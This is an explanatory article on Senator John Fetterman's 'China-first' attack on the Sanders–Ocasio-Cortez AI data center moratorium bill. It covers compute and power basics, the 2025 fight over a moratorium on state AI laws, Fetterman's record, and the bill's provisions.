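# John Fetterman's "China-first" criticism of Democrats over AI regulation

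## Data centers, moratoriums and John Fetterman

In 2026 John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, accused members of his party of turning against artificial intelligence (AI) to China's benefit. His main target was a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Their bill would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Fetterman called such a halt "lunacy" and a "China-first" policy. Whether he is right depends largely on what the data centers are used for.

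### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Ordinary data centers store email, stream films and process bank payments. AI data centers rely mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Many sites do both kinds of work, so any law about "AI data centers" has to define which buildings it covers.

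The chips are used mainly to train models and to run them. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The program does this across trillions of words. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so companies place them close together. Running a finished model for users is called inference. Each word of an answer requires a new round of calculation, and a model that works alone for hours on a programming task needs far more calculation than one that answers a single question.

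Builders measure data centers in watts because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing a building can do. An Nvidia H100, a GPU that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to perhaps 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of power can therefore run about 70,000 such chips, and a site with a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) about 700,000. An average American home draws around 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so the gigawatt site uses as much electricity as some 800,000 homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a count of chips soon goes out of date, but the power supply still limits how much computing a site can do. Power is also often the hardest thing to get, because a company can order chips and put up a building faster than a utility can add power plants and transmission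 lines.

The company uses all this electricity for compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. With ten times as many chips, a company could in principle finish the same run in ten days, or spend the 100 days on a run ten times as large.

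AI companies want more compute because models tend to improve, in a fairly regular way, as developers train them with more of it. The returns diminish, so each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. Researchers also need chips for experiments before a big training run, and a company without enough chips for inference has to ration its product or turn customers away. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, can also yield more capability from the same compute, which makes the effect of a construction halt harder to estimate.

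### Two proposals with one name

A data center moratorium is a legal halt to building new data centers, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is the best-known example. Such a moratorium limits growth in the supply of compute but does not by itself shut down data centers that are already running.

A year earlier, "AI moratorium" meant nearly the opposite. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Donald Trump's large bill of tax breaks and spending cuts. This state-law moratorium would have restrained governments and left companies freer. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that lawmakers began with an outright ban, then changed it so that only states that backed off AI regulation could get certain federal subsidies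 for broadband or AI infrastructure.

Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. People in both parties opposed the plan. Most Republican governors wrote to Congress to object, and so did parents who blamed online products for their children's deaths. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, then tried a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

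Under that compromise, as printed in the Congressional Record, a state that took the federal money could not, for five years, enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But even those laws had to avoid an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies would have had ample room to dispute the meaning of that phrase in court.

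Blackburn backed out within a day or so and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole section. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Fetterman and Sanders both voted for the amendment.

Fetterman's vote to remove Cruz's proposal is weak evidence of what he thinks about state regulation, because by then senators had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz had already withdrawn his compromise and suggested that the Senate drop the section by voice vote. When Blackburn insisted on a roll call, Cruz himself voted to delete his proposal. The debate is better evidence of where the China argument came from. Cruz told the Senate that "Communist China" had "hated the deal" and wanted to beat the United States in the race for AI. He offered no evidence that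 China hated the deal, and Brown and O'Brien point out that he left the many Republican opponents off his list of those to blame. Cruz, a Republican, was linking opponents of his AI policy with Beijing nearly a year before Fetterman's "China-first" remark.

The idea returned in November 2025, when Trump asked Congress to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans looked to attach it to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated additions because Congress almost always passes it. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) quoted Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who said states had to take the lead because Washington had failed to write suitable legislation. White House aides believed any slowdown could hurt a narrow American lead over China.

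The Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) wrote to their Democratic colleagues, urging them to vote against the defense bill if it contained "the AI moratorium", meaning the ban on state laws. They warned that the ban could keep states from dealing with rising electricity prices and the environmental effects of data centers. Whether it would have done so depended on the wording. The ban in the July compromise covered laws about AI models and systems, and an ordinary zoning or water rule for a building is not obviously such a law. Still, the two moratoriums are easy to confuse. Opposing "the AI moratorium" in November 2025 meant defending the power to regulate, but now it may mean defending the freedom to build. Sanders rejects the state-law moratorium and supports a halt to construction, and the two positions are consistent.

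Congress left the provision out of the defense bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

The effort in Congress has since turned toward preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The state-law moratorium was also a form of preemption, but it would have held back state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Newer drafts add federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which combined the three-year override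 with a federal framework for AI. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced systems. In September, Senate negotiators went further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. As of that month, preemption was still a proposal, but some Democrats were now helping to write it.

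### Fetterman and his party

Fetterman came to national politics from the left. From 2006 to 2019 he was mayor of Braddock, a poor steel town of about 2,000 people outside Pittsburgh. In 2016 he backed Sanders for president and lost the Democratic primary for Senate. He became Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor in 2019, won a Republican-held Senate seat in 2022 and took office in January 2023. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and a friend of his, recalls in Raw Story's *Fetterman's Senate Republican pal ducks question on party switch* (2026) that people expected him to be "left of left".

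Fetterman's sharpest disagreements with his party have since been over Israel and his friendliness to Trump, according to Axios' *Fetterman praises Trump in bombshell GOP convention video*. In April 2026 he opposed two measures to block weapons sales to Israel that most Senate Democrats supported. A month later he was the only Democrat to vote against advancing a resolution to halt American strikes on Iran, and his vote was decisive because the motion failed 49–50.

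On immigration, Fetterman co-sponsored the Laken Riley Act in January 2025, a Republican bill that requires the federal government to detain unauthorized immigrants accused of theft and certain other crimes. He also voted for Kristi Noem as Trump's homeland security secretary, and later to advance the nomination of her successor, Markwayne Mullin. During the 2025 government shutdown, he was one of a handful of Democrats who voted for Republican bills to reopen the government.

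King (2026) notes in *John Fetterman doesn’t matter anymore* that Fetterman is the least loyal Democrat in the Senate by the usual measure, the news service CQ Roll Call's count of how often senators side with their party when a majority of Democrats oppose a majority of Republicans. Fetterman says that he "votes overwhelmingly" with his party. Both statements can be true, since the lowest-ranked senator in a disciplined party can still vote with it most of the time. For instance, a few hours after the 99–1 vote in July 2025, he joined every other Democrat in voting against Trump's tax and spending bill.

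Many Pennsylvania Democrats disapprove of Fetterman's breaks with the party. In an August 2026 poll by The Philadelphia Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University, 69% of the state's Democratic voters had an unfavorable opinion of him. Two-thirds of Democrats likely to vote said he supported Trump too often, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers*. Neither figure shows that his views on AI reduced his support, although data centers are unpopular with the same voters. Republicans have warmed to him, and the poll found that those in Pennsylvania viewed him more favorably than they viewed their own party's senator, Dave McCormick. Political operatives in both parties told Axios that he could not win a Democratic primary in 2028, when his seat is next up for election.

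On September 9, 2026, less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, Fetterman appeared by video at the Republican convention in Dallas. He spoke for just over a minute, in front of a steel mill, to introduce McCormick. Cooper (2026), in *Democratic Sen. Fetterman speaks at a GOP midterm convention, fueling party-switch fears*, reports that Fetterman promised to work with Trump to defend "the steel way of life" and to reject "the extremes and socialism". He did not name any Democrats. Later that evening, he said in a statement that he would not switch parties and would still be the Democrats' 51st vote if they won the Senate. In July, he had said he would leave the party only if it became "the anti-Israel party".

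In October Trump openly encouraged him to become a Republican anyway, as ABC News reported in *Trump urges Sen. John Fetterman to switch parties and become a Republican* (2026). A switch could have mattered a great deal then, because Republicans held the Senate 53–47 and Democrats needed to gain four seats to take it. Democrats won the Senate on November 3, and by the next morning King put their new majority at 54 or more. Malcolm Kenyatta, a Democratic state representative in Pennsylvania, boasted that the party had "Fetterman proofed" the Senate. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to lose his vote and still have a majority, so he will have less leverage over AI bills and everything else.

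Fetterman was still a Democrat on December 2, 2026, when Raw Story again raised the question of whether he would switch parties. He had recently told a reporter, "I would make a pretty bad Republican." His term runs until January 2029, and he has not said whether he will seek another.

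## What Fetterman said and how he argues it

### The record, March to October 2026

On March 25, 2026, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill, Fetterman shared a screenshot of an Axios headline about it on X. "The emerging chassis of AI must be built by America," he wrote. By "chassis," or frame, he probably meant the models and data centers on which other products will run. He said the country could adopt "appropriate guardrails" without handing the win to China. Politicians use "guardrails" to mean AI rules that stop short of halting construction or development. He ended, "A moratorium is China First." Fox News and Latin Times both printed the three-sentence post in full.

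Fetterman endorsed Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's description of a moratorium as a "surrender flag". Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, also quotes him as saying, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Another Democrat, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, called a moratorium "idiocy" the same day, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

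In May, Fetterman reportedly used harsher language, accusing Democrats of becoming "anti-AI" and calling a moratorium "lunacy" and "China-first". Those quotations are second-hand and their setting is uncertain, so the March post, which he wrote himself, is a better guide to what he means by "China-first".

Fetterman set out his general complaint about the party at greater length that month, without discussing AI policy. In *Become a Republican?*, a May 7 op-ed for The Washington Post, he told Democrats that they could not just be the opposite of whatever Trump says. He wrote that if the president came out for ice cream, they would suddenly hate it. Six days later, in an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason titled *John Fetterman*, he recalled that the left he supported in 2016 had cared mostly about issues like the minimum wage. Now, he said, it stood with Cuba, Venezuela and the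 Iranian regime and was becoming "increasingly anti-American". He also placed Ukraine and Taiwan in "a global fight for democracy versus autocracy". Someone with that view has a reason to care which country leads in AI, even if the two countries' models can do the same things.

Fetterman and McCormick then discussed AI on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, in an episode released about June 10. An American lead over China of six to eight months came up in the episode, a figure that is missing from Fetterman's posts. The lead is the time the best Chinese models need to match what the best American ones can already do.

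In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that companies such as Amazon and Google use. Fetterman described it as a win for China, according to The Center Square, a news service. That is harder to show for a state moratorium than for a national one, because a company that cannot build near Buffalo can build in Ohio instead. China gains only if the moratorium reduces or delays total American construction.

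Axios reported on August 10 that Sanders was now calling for a pause in AI development itself, which would go well beyond stopping new buildings. Fetterman replied that China loves to hear that. He wrote that America had to lead, "otherwise we live under China's rules".

On August 18, Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, signed an executive order restricting new data center projects. Four days later, Fetterman shared a Semafor article headlined "China closes the gap in AI race with US" and wrote that "China continues to fuel and benefit from our overreaction". He also rejected "political pandering" over data centers and "AI doomsdaying". The Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order* presents the post as a response to Shapiro, though Fetterman did not name Shapiro or the order in it.

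On August 31, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only reason for a community not to want data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor", and that places that wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign". He added that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers. A few hours later, Fetterman said that he agreed and that the country had to win "the war for AI supremacy over China". He acknowledged the political risk, saying, "There's nothing more damaging to a Democrat than agreeing with Trump AND data centers". He is not courting his own party's voters with this position, since 77% of Pennsylvania Democrats opposed building data centers for AI in the August survey by The Philadelphia Inquirer and its partners.

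On September 18, Fetterman told a Pittsburgh audience by video that the AI race was comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Fetterman compares AI race to Manhattan Project*, 2026). He and McCormick repeated the comparison in "How to Regulate AI", their October 1 op-ed for The Free Press, an online news outlet.

### The argument, premise by premise

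Fetterman's posts are only two or three sentences long, so his argument has to be put together from all of these statements. It starts from the idea that AI is coming whatever Congress does. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026) quotes the October op-ed, in which the two senators name three "inescapable realities", including "the inevitability of the AI revolution". Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, had argued much the same in February, writing in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that no amount of regulation will stop AI and that slowing down lets China write the rules. Engineers in several countries already know how to build these systems. On this view, an American law can affect who builds the most capable ones, and where, but cannot keep them from existing. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle when they will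 be built, which is mostly what supporters of a pause are arguing about.

Fetterman links data centers to AI leadership loosely, writing that "AI supremacy and energy dominance" underpin national security. McCormick is more direct: "To win the AI race, we must build more compute." A shortage of compute would hold back research and sales as well as training. A country that stopped building for one year might also lose considerably more than a year of growth, because utilities plan power plants and transmission lines years ahead, and a developer that cancels its orders for transformers and turbines will probably go to the back of the line when it reorders.

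Congress can halt data center construction in the United States but not in China. When a reporter asked Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez about China at their press conference in March, Sanders answered that "in a sane world" the leaders of the two countries would sit down together so that nobody went "over the edge". Fetterman's argument therefore also assumes that no such agreement is available, or at least that none would come before the American halt began to hurt. Fox News reports that the bill would also prohibit exports of AI computer hardware to countries without similar safeguards. If that worked, it would slow China too, but Fetterman's posts don't mention it.

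The lead of six to eight months matters because a pause would use it up. Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese developers keep improving at the normal American pace, and a halt cuts American progress to a fraction f of that pace. After t months the remaining lead is L − (1 − f)t, which reaches zero at t = L/(1 − f). A seven-month lead would last seven months if the halt stopped American progress completely, 14 months if progress continued at half speed, and nearly three years at 80% of normal speed. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium has no fixed end, so on these assumptions it could use up the whole lead if it slowed American progress at all. How soon depends on how much halting new construction would slow work in existing buildings, which Fetterman does not estimate.

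Last, Fetterman argues that whichever country leads in AI will set the rules, though he does not explain which rules he means. This claim raises the stakes from lost business to something like national survival. In October he and McCormick wrote that if the United States ceded AI leadership to China, "we risk surrendering our way of life". McCormick has said that victory would give China military, economic and technological supremacy.

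If Chinese developers can match an American model within eight months, the American lead is short, and so far it has not let Washington dictate much to Beijing. It is therefore hard to see why being a few months behind would force Americans to live by Chinese rules. A defender of Fetterman could answer that small leads will soon matter more. An AI system that speeds up AI research could help the country that has it first pull further ahead, and one that finds software flaws could give that country a period of military advantage. That may well be right, but the argument then depends on a forecast about how AI will develop, which Fetterman has to defend as well as the slogan.

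The Manhattan Project comparison has the same difficulty. The United States began that program largely from fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and after winning that race it kept its monopoly for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. But a bomb either works or does not, whereas AI models improve by degrees and several companies are usually close together. If AI turns out to have a threshold like the bomb's, the comparison is a good one. However, the Army ran the Manhattan Project and the government owned its main plants, so following that precedent for AI would mean far more public control than the guardrails Fetterman has in mind.

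### McCormick's longer version

McCormick had already made the case at length on July 29, in a speech to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group. The text, in *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2026), is more careful than anything Fetterman has posted. McCormick said that he distrusted both the "doomers" who predict mass unemployment and the "utopians" who resist any guardrails, and that he did not understand AI as well as he should. He then discussed jobs, wealth, children, national security and infrastructure.

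On national security, he also proposed ways to slow China down, which Fetterman's posts do not. He wants Congress to pass his Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from renting advanced chips through the cloud. He also wants the administration to keep cracking down on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. These measures address a weakness in the case for building data centers. A data center in Pennsylvania adds to American compute only if Americans use it. If a Chinese company can rent the chips, or copy the finished model through its answers, more construction in America can help both countries.

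Fetterman complained that $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment was stuck waiting for permits, and promoted his bill to release it. But he also blamed the industry for people's objections. "Communities are saying no because industry has not earned their trust," he said. He said developers had bought land through shell companies, come to hearings "with lawyers instead of answers", and hidden basic facts about power and water.

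As a remedy, Fetterman proposed a covenant between companies and communities. Developers would pay for their own power and transmission and stop seeking tax abatements. They would cool their machines efficiently, choose sites responsibly, comply with their permits, hire locally and support local schools. They would also publish their plans for power, water, land and taxes in plain language while residents could still change the deal. He pointed to Homer City and Shippingport in Pennsylvania, where new gas-fired plants are to power data centers and each add a gigawatt to the grid.

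McCormick said that the country did not have to choose between a moratorium and a buildout that "steamrolls communities". This is the best support for Fetterman's claim in March that guardrails and winning are compatible, because it gives some idea of what the guardrails would be. McCormick asks developers for much the same things as supporters of the moratorium do. Ocasio-Cortez said in March that AI development could continue once companies were providing their own energy and no longer taking a free ride on the public. The moratorium bill would require an end to government subsidies for AI data centers and protection against higher electricity bills. The two sides disagree about when these protections must be in place and who enforces them. The bill would pause construction until the protections are law, whereas McCormick would let construction continue while each community negotiates.

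His approach is fast and leaves room for places that want the investment. Its weakness is that a community's bargaining power comes from its ability to refuse. McCormick warned local leaders who "reflexively reject" data centers that they risked losing investment and jobs. But without a law behind them, residents of a small township have little besides refusal to hold a large company to its promises. By his own count, more than 300 local bans had passed by then, and they may well have helped persuade him to support the covenant.

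### Three meanings of "China-first"

The label "China-first" inverts Trump's "America First," and people can understand it as quite different accusations. The mildest is that a moratorium would benefit China, whatever its sponsors intend. Fetterman has consistently made this claim, in March about the federal bill, in July about New York, and in August about Sanders's proposed pause in development. All the premises above support only this claim. It is a prediction, so evidence about chips, power and the pace of research can confirm or refute it.

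In the March post, Fetterman applied the "China-first" label to the policy and not to its sponsors, and he has not, in any dated post, accused Sanders or Ocasio-Cortez of wanting China to win. The label does suggest a much more serious accusation, that the people behind the moratorium put China's interests ahead of their own country's, since "America First" is a statement about priorities. "Surrender flag" comes closer to that accusation, because people surrender on purpose. When he called the party's base "increasingly anti-American" in the Reason interview, he was talking about Cuba, Venezuela and Iran. McCormick went a little further in July, saying that the doomers "sometimes seem to root against America". The bill itself is evidence against any charge of disloyalty, because legislators who wanted to help China would be unlikely to include a clause that could cut off its supply of American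 AI hardware.

The label can also suggest that China stirs up the opposition, a claim Fetterman took up in August. On August 22 he wrote that China was fueling the American overreaction as well as benefiting from it, and on August 31 that the Chinese "foment the 'anti' argument through misinformation". Grabien's *Fetterman*, online by September 3, is a clip from a broadcast interview in which he said that "a lot of the opposition has been driven by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. His claim goes further than Trump's August 31 post about how pleased China must be, because it makes China a cause of the backlash as well as a beneficiary.

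McCormick had raised foreign influence a month earlier, in more limited terms. He said that Chinese and Russian outlets were warning Americans about electricity bills and water while Beijing cut power costs for its own AI sites, and he advised people to take note when an adversary urges them to stop building what it is racing to build. On August 27 he shared reports on a Republican-led investigation into the Chinese ties of nonprofits that oppose data centers, and wrote that Chinese money "may be funding" such groups. Hostile news coverage and possible funding of some groups do not show that a foreign party is driving much of the opposition. That claim needs evidence about what changed people's minds, and Fetterman gave none in his posts or in the clip. It also fits badly with McCormick's own explanation that communities refuse data centers because developers have behaved badly.

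Even good evidence of Chinese propaganda would not settle the main question. If a Chinese outlet warns Pennsylvanians that their electricity bills will rise, the warning can be checked against the bills. McCormick's advice does give some indication of what Beijing wants, since a government that encourages its rival to stop building presumably thinks it would gain if the rival did. But Beijing might just want Americans to quarrel, in which case it would amplify any argument that divided them.

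In the same clip, Fetterman answered one of the complaints on its merits. He said that data centers consume "maybe one tenth of 1%" and compared them with almonds. He did not say what the percentage referred to, but the comparison suggests he meant water, since almonds are notorious for needing so much of it. He added that Pennsylvania is rich in energy, water and land. This is a better reply than blaming Beijing because critics can check it. However, a national percentage does little to address the concerns of a town whose wells or river would supply a single large site.

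### Which rules he accepts

In March, Fetterman accepted "appropriate guardrails" without naming any. His October op-ed with McCormick is more specific. The two senators write that AI needs guardrails "just as every safe car needs a gas pedal, brake, and seat belts", and they begin with children and workers, whom they call the "uncompromisables". They argue that the federal government must set national safeguards against the exploitation of children by AI, such as minimum ages for using it. For workers, they want training and continued vigilance. They say early data suggest AI is creating jobs, especially blue-collar ones, but they recall what globalization did to the Pennsylvania towns where they grew up.

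They also worry about the concentration of wealth and want all Americans to have "an ownership stake in the financial windfall of AI". Their method probably differs from Sanders's, though the goal sounds similar. In his July speech, McCormick rejected a Sanders proposal to take half of the industry's equity, which he said would cripple the economy, and cited savings accounts and tax credits as models for spreading ownership voluntarily.

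By the time Fetterman and McCormick wrote their op-ed, the safety of the models themselves had become a more pressing subject. An Anthropic employee had resigned in September with a warning that AI could end humanity, and some industry leaders had called for a slowdown. In the week of the op-ed, Trump hosted a White House summit that produced a voluntary accord for companies to put new models through internal and external safety reviews. Fetterman and McCormick called the accord a "positive starting point" and said that more would be required. Their three "inescapable realities" include "the limits of our understanding of the technology", a premise that supporters of a pause could also accept. But the op-ed is far from the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would let construction resume only after Congress had required the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release.

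In March, Fetterman used "China-first" to criticize a halt to construction, not regulation in general. He applied it to a headline about the moratorium bill, just after endorsing guardrails. He has since used the China argument more broadly. In August he used it against Sanders's call to pause development, which is also a kind of halt. It is unclear whether his August 22 complaint about "overreaction" was aimed at a halt too. Four days earlier, Shapiro had described his own order as the "strictest guardrails in the nation", but it still lets developers build if they meet its terms. If Fetterman had that order in mind, he was accusing a fellow Democrat of helping China with the kind of rule he had endorsed in March.

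## The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill and the case for a pause

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, as S. 4214, with no cosponsors. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. Nine Democrats joined her that day, according to her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By the end of August, the House bill had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which lists the two versions as the same. The Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee at that point, and the House bill was in the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees.

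On November 17, after the midterms, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, but they would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029. For now it matters mostly as a detailed statement of what supporters of a national halt want.

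### Which data centers the halt would cover

The bill treats all the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on adjoining sites, as a single data center if the same company or group of companies owns or operates them. A developer therefore could not avoid the law by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. A data center counts as an AI data center if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale". Regardless of its use, it also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts.

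Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* describes the covered sites as those that run AI at scale and also exceed certain electrical loads. But the bill joins the two tests with "or", so a five-megawatt building full of AI chips could be covered too. That would depend largely on the meaning of "at scale", which the bill doesn't define.

Twenty megawatts is small by current industry standards. It would power about 14,000 H100 chips, enough to finish the 3.5 × 10^25-operation training run described earlier in about 70 days. The rack threshold is also low. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so two in one rack reach the threshold. Racks of ordinary business servers usually stay below it.

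The power and cooling test would also cover some machines that have little to do with commercial AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has liquid cooling and draws about 30 megawatts. The bill has no exemption for government or university computers, so on its face it would forbid an upgrade to El Capitan. The test is probably this broad because inspectors can't easily tell what a half-finished building is for. A developer could describe any large site as ordinary cloud storage, but would have trouble hiding the pipes and power lines that AI chips need.

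From the day the bill became law, "construction or upgrading" of covered sites could not "commence or proceed." The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way, and the bill has no grace period or exception for companies that already hold permits. The ban on "upgrading" is nearly as important, because without it companies could keep adding compute by replacing old chips with better ones. The bill does not define "upgrading," so it is unclear whether replacing a broken server with a newer model would count.

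### What would end it

Congress would have to pass one or more further laws before construction could resume. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they are "safe and effective", the standard that American law sets for new drugs. Companies now release AI models without such approval. The reviewers would have to consider working families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".

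The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth among the public. The bill leaves the method open. Common Dreams mentions a separate Sanders proposal for this, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It is probably the plan McCormick attacked in July, which would take half of the industry's equity.

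The remaining conditions apply to any AI data center built or upgraded after the halt. It could not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to approve or reject it.

Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally. Almost any useful AI product will put somebody out of work, and a data center on a grid with gas plants adds some emissions. But no court or agency would have to decide whether Congress had met the conditions, because the moratorium ends only when a new law "expressly terminates" it. Since one Congress cannot bind the next, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are effectively political demands.

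The lack of an end date is a more serious problem. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026) noted that projects could be on hold for years, since Congress was far from passing any AI legislation, let alone laws the two sponsors would consider strong. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the bill the halt would continue until Congress acted. Forty-one senators who preferred the halt to any compromise could probably keep it in place by filibuster.

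Sanders blames the industry's political spending for Congress's failure to act, and on that view an open-ended halt makes sense. Companies that now pay to prevent regulation would need Congress to pass some before they could build. If the halt had a fixed term, like the one year in New York's state moratorium, they could wait for it to end. But the same companies could also spend their money campaigning for repeal, and each month of idle construction sites would strengthen their case. A compromise would be a halt that expires after a year or two unless Congress renews it. This would put less pressure on the industry, but the halt could not become permanent just because Congress failed to act.

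### One site under the bill

Suppose a company owns a campus in western Pennsylvania with a 100-megawatt hall in operation, a second hall of the same size half built, and a field where it plans a third. When the bill becomes law, the first hall keeps running. The company can still use the roughly 70,000 chips there to answer users' questions and train new models, but it cannot replace them with newer chips that do more work on the same power.

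Work on the second hall stops, perhaps before it has a roof, because the bill makes no allowance for securing an unfinished building. Construction of the third hall doesn't begin. The company may sue for compensation. In a 2002 case about a building moratorium around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium does not automatically entitle owners to payment, but it suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year. A halt with no end date would give the company a better argument than the Tahoe landowners had. If another company is building a gas-fired plant next door to supply the campus, it can continue, but it may have trouble borrowing for a plant that has lost its main customer.

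The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on the campus, covering its finances, electricity, water, emissions, noise, wages, number of jobs, and any land and utility agreements. Companies often keep such details confidential, so this part of the bill would be useful even without a halt. The report must also include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many owners have accepted state tax exemptions on their servers, and if those exemptions count as subsidies, these owners could not honestly certify this. The bill does not specify what would happen to them.

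If the company quietly kept building, the secretary could subpoena its records, demand written answers, inspect the site and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term. The Justice Department could probably ask a court to stop the work, and few companies would defy a court order over something as visible as a construction site. The threat to withhold permits is limited because states and local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs.

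Suppose Congress ends the halt three years later. The company can resume work on the second hall only if the community agrees and the finished building meets the new rules on bills, subsidies, labor and the environment. The first hall is exempt from those rules until the company upgrades it.

### The sponsors' case

Environmental groups were the first to ask for a national halt to data center construction. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025, and in December it led more than 200 groups in a letter to congressional leaders about electricity bills and the climate. Sanders then became the first lawmaker to support them, according to Noor in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. This history helps explain why the bill restricts buildings although most of its sponsors' reasons concern AI itself. In a February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium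 On Data Center Construction*, Sanders agreed with local officials' concerns about land, water and electricity costs but said they were not the only ones.

Sanders's main argument is that a few billionaires are making decisions about the economy and the future of humanity that belong to the public. When he endorsed a moratorium in December, he said it would "give democracy a chance to catch up", as E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* reported. Congress has done "virtually nothing", he said in an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). At the March press conference, he suggested that $150 million or more in campaign money might explain the inaction, according to VTDigger (2026). Ocasio-Cortez called the story of AI "a story of corruption" and warned that companies collect data from people's phones and homes and now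 use AI to exploit it automatically.

The sponsors rely on some weak numbers about jobs. Sanders's office estimated in an October 2025 report that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs within ten years. His staff got that number largely by asking ChatGPT to assess descriptions of occupations, so it is not a reliable forecast. Ocasio-Cortez said that AI was responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025. That figure appears to come from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give, and it was under 5% of the year's total. The sponsors have better support in the statements of executives, many of which their bill quotes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Executives can exaggerate what their products will do, but if they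 mean what they say, a government should have some plan for the workers.

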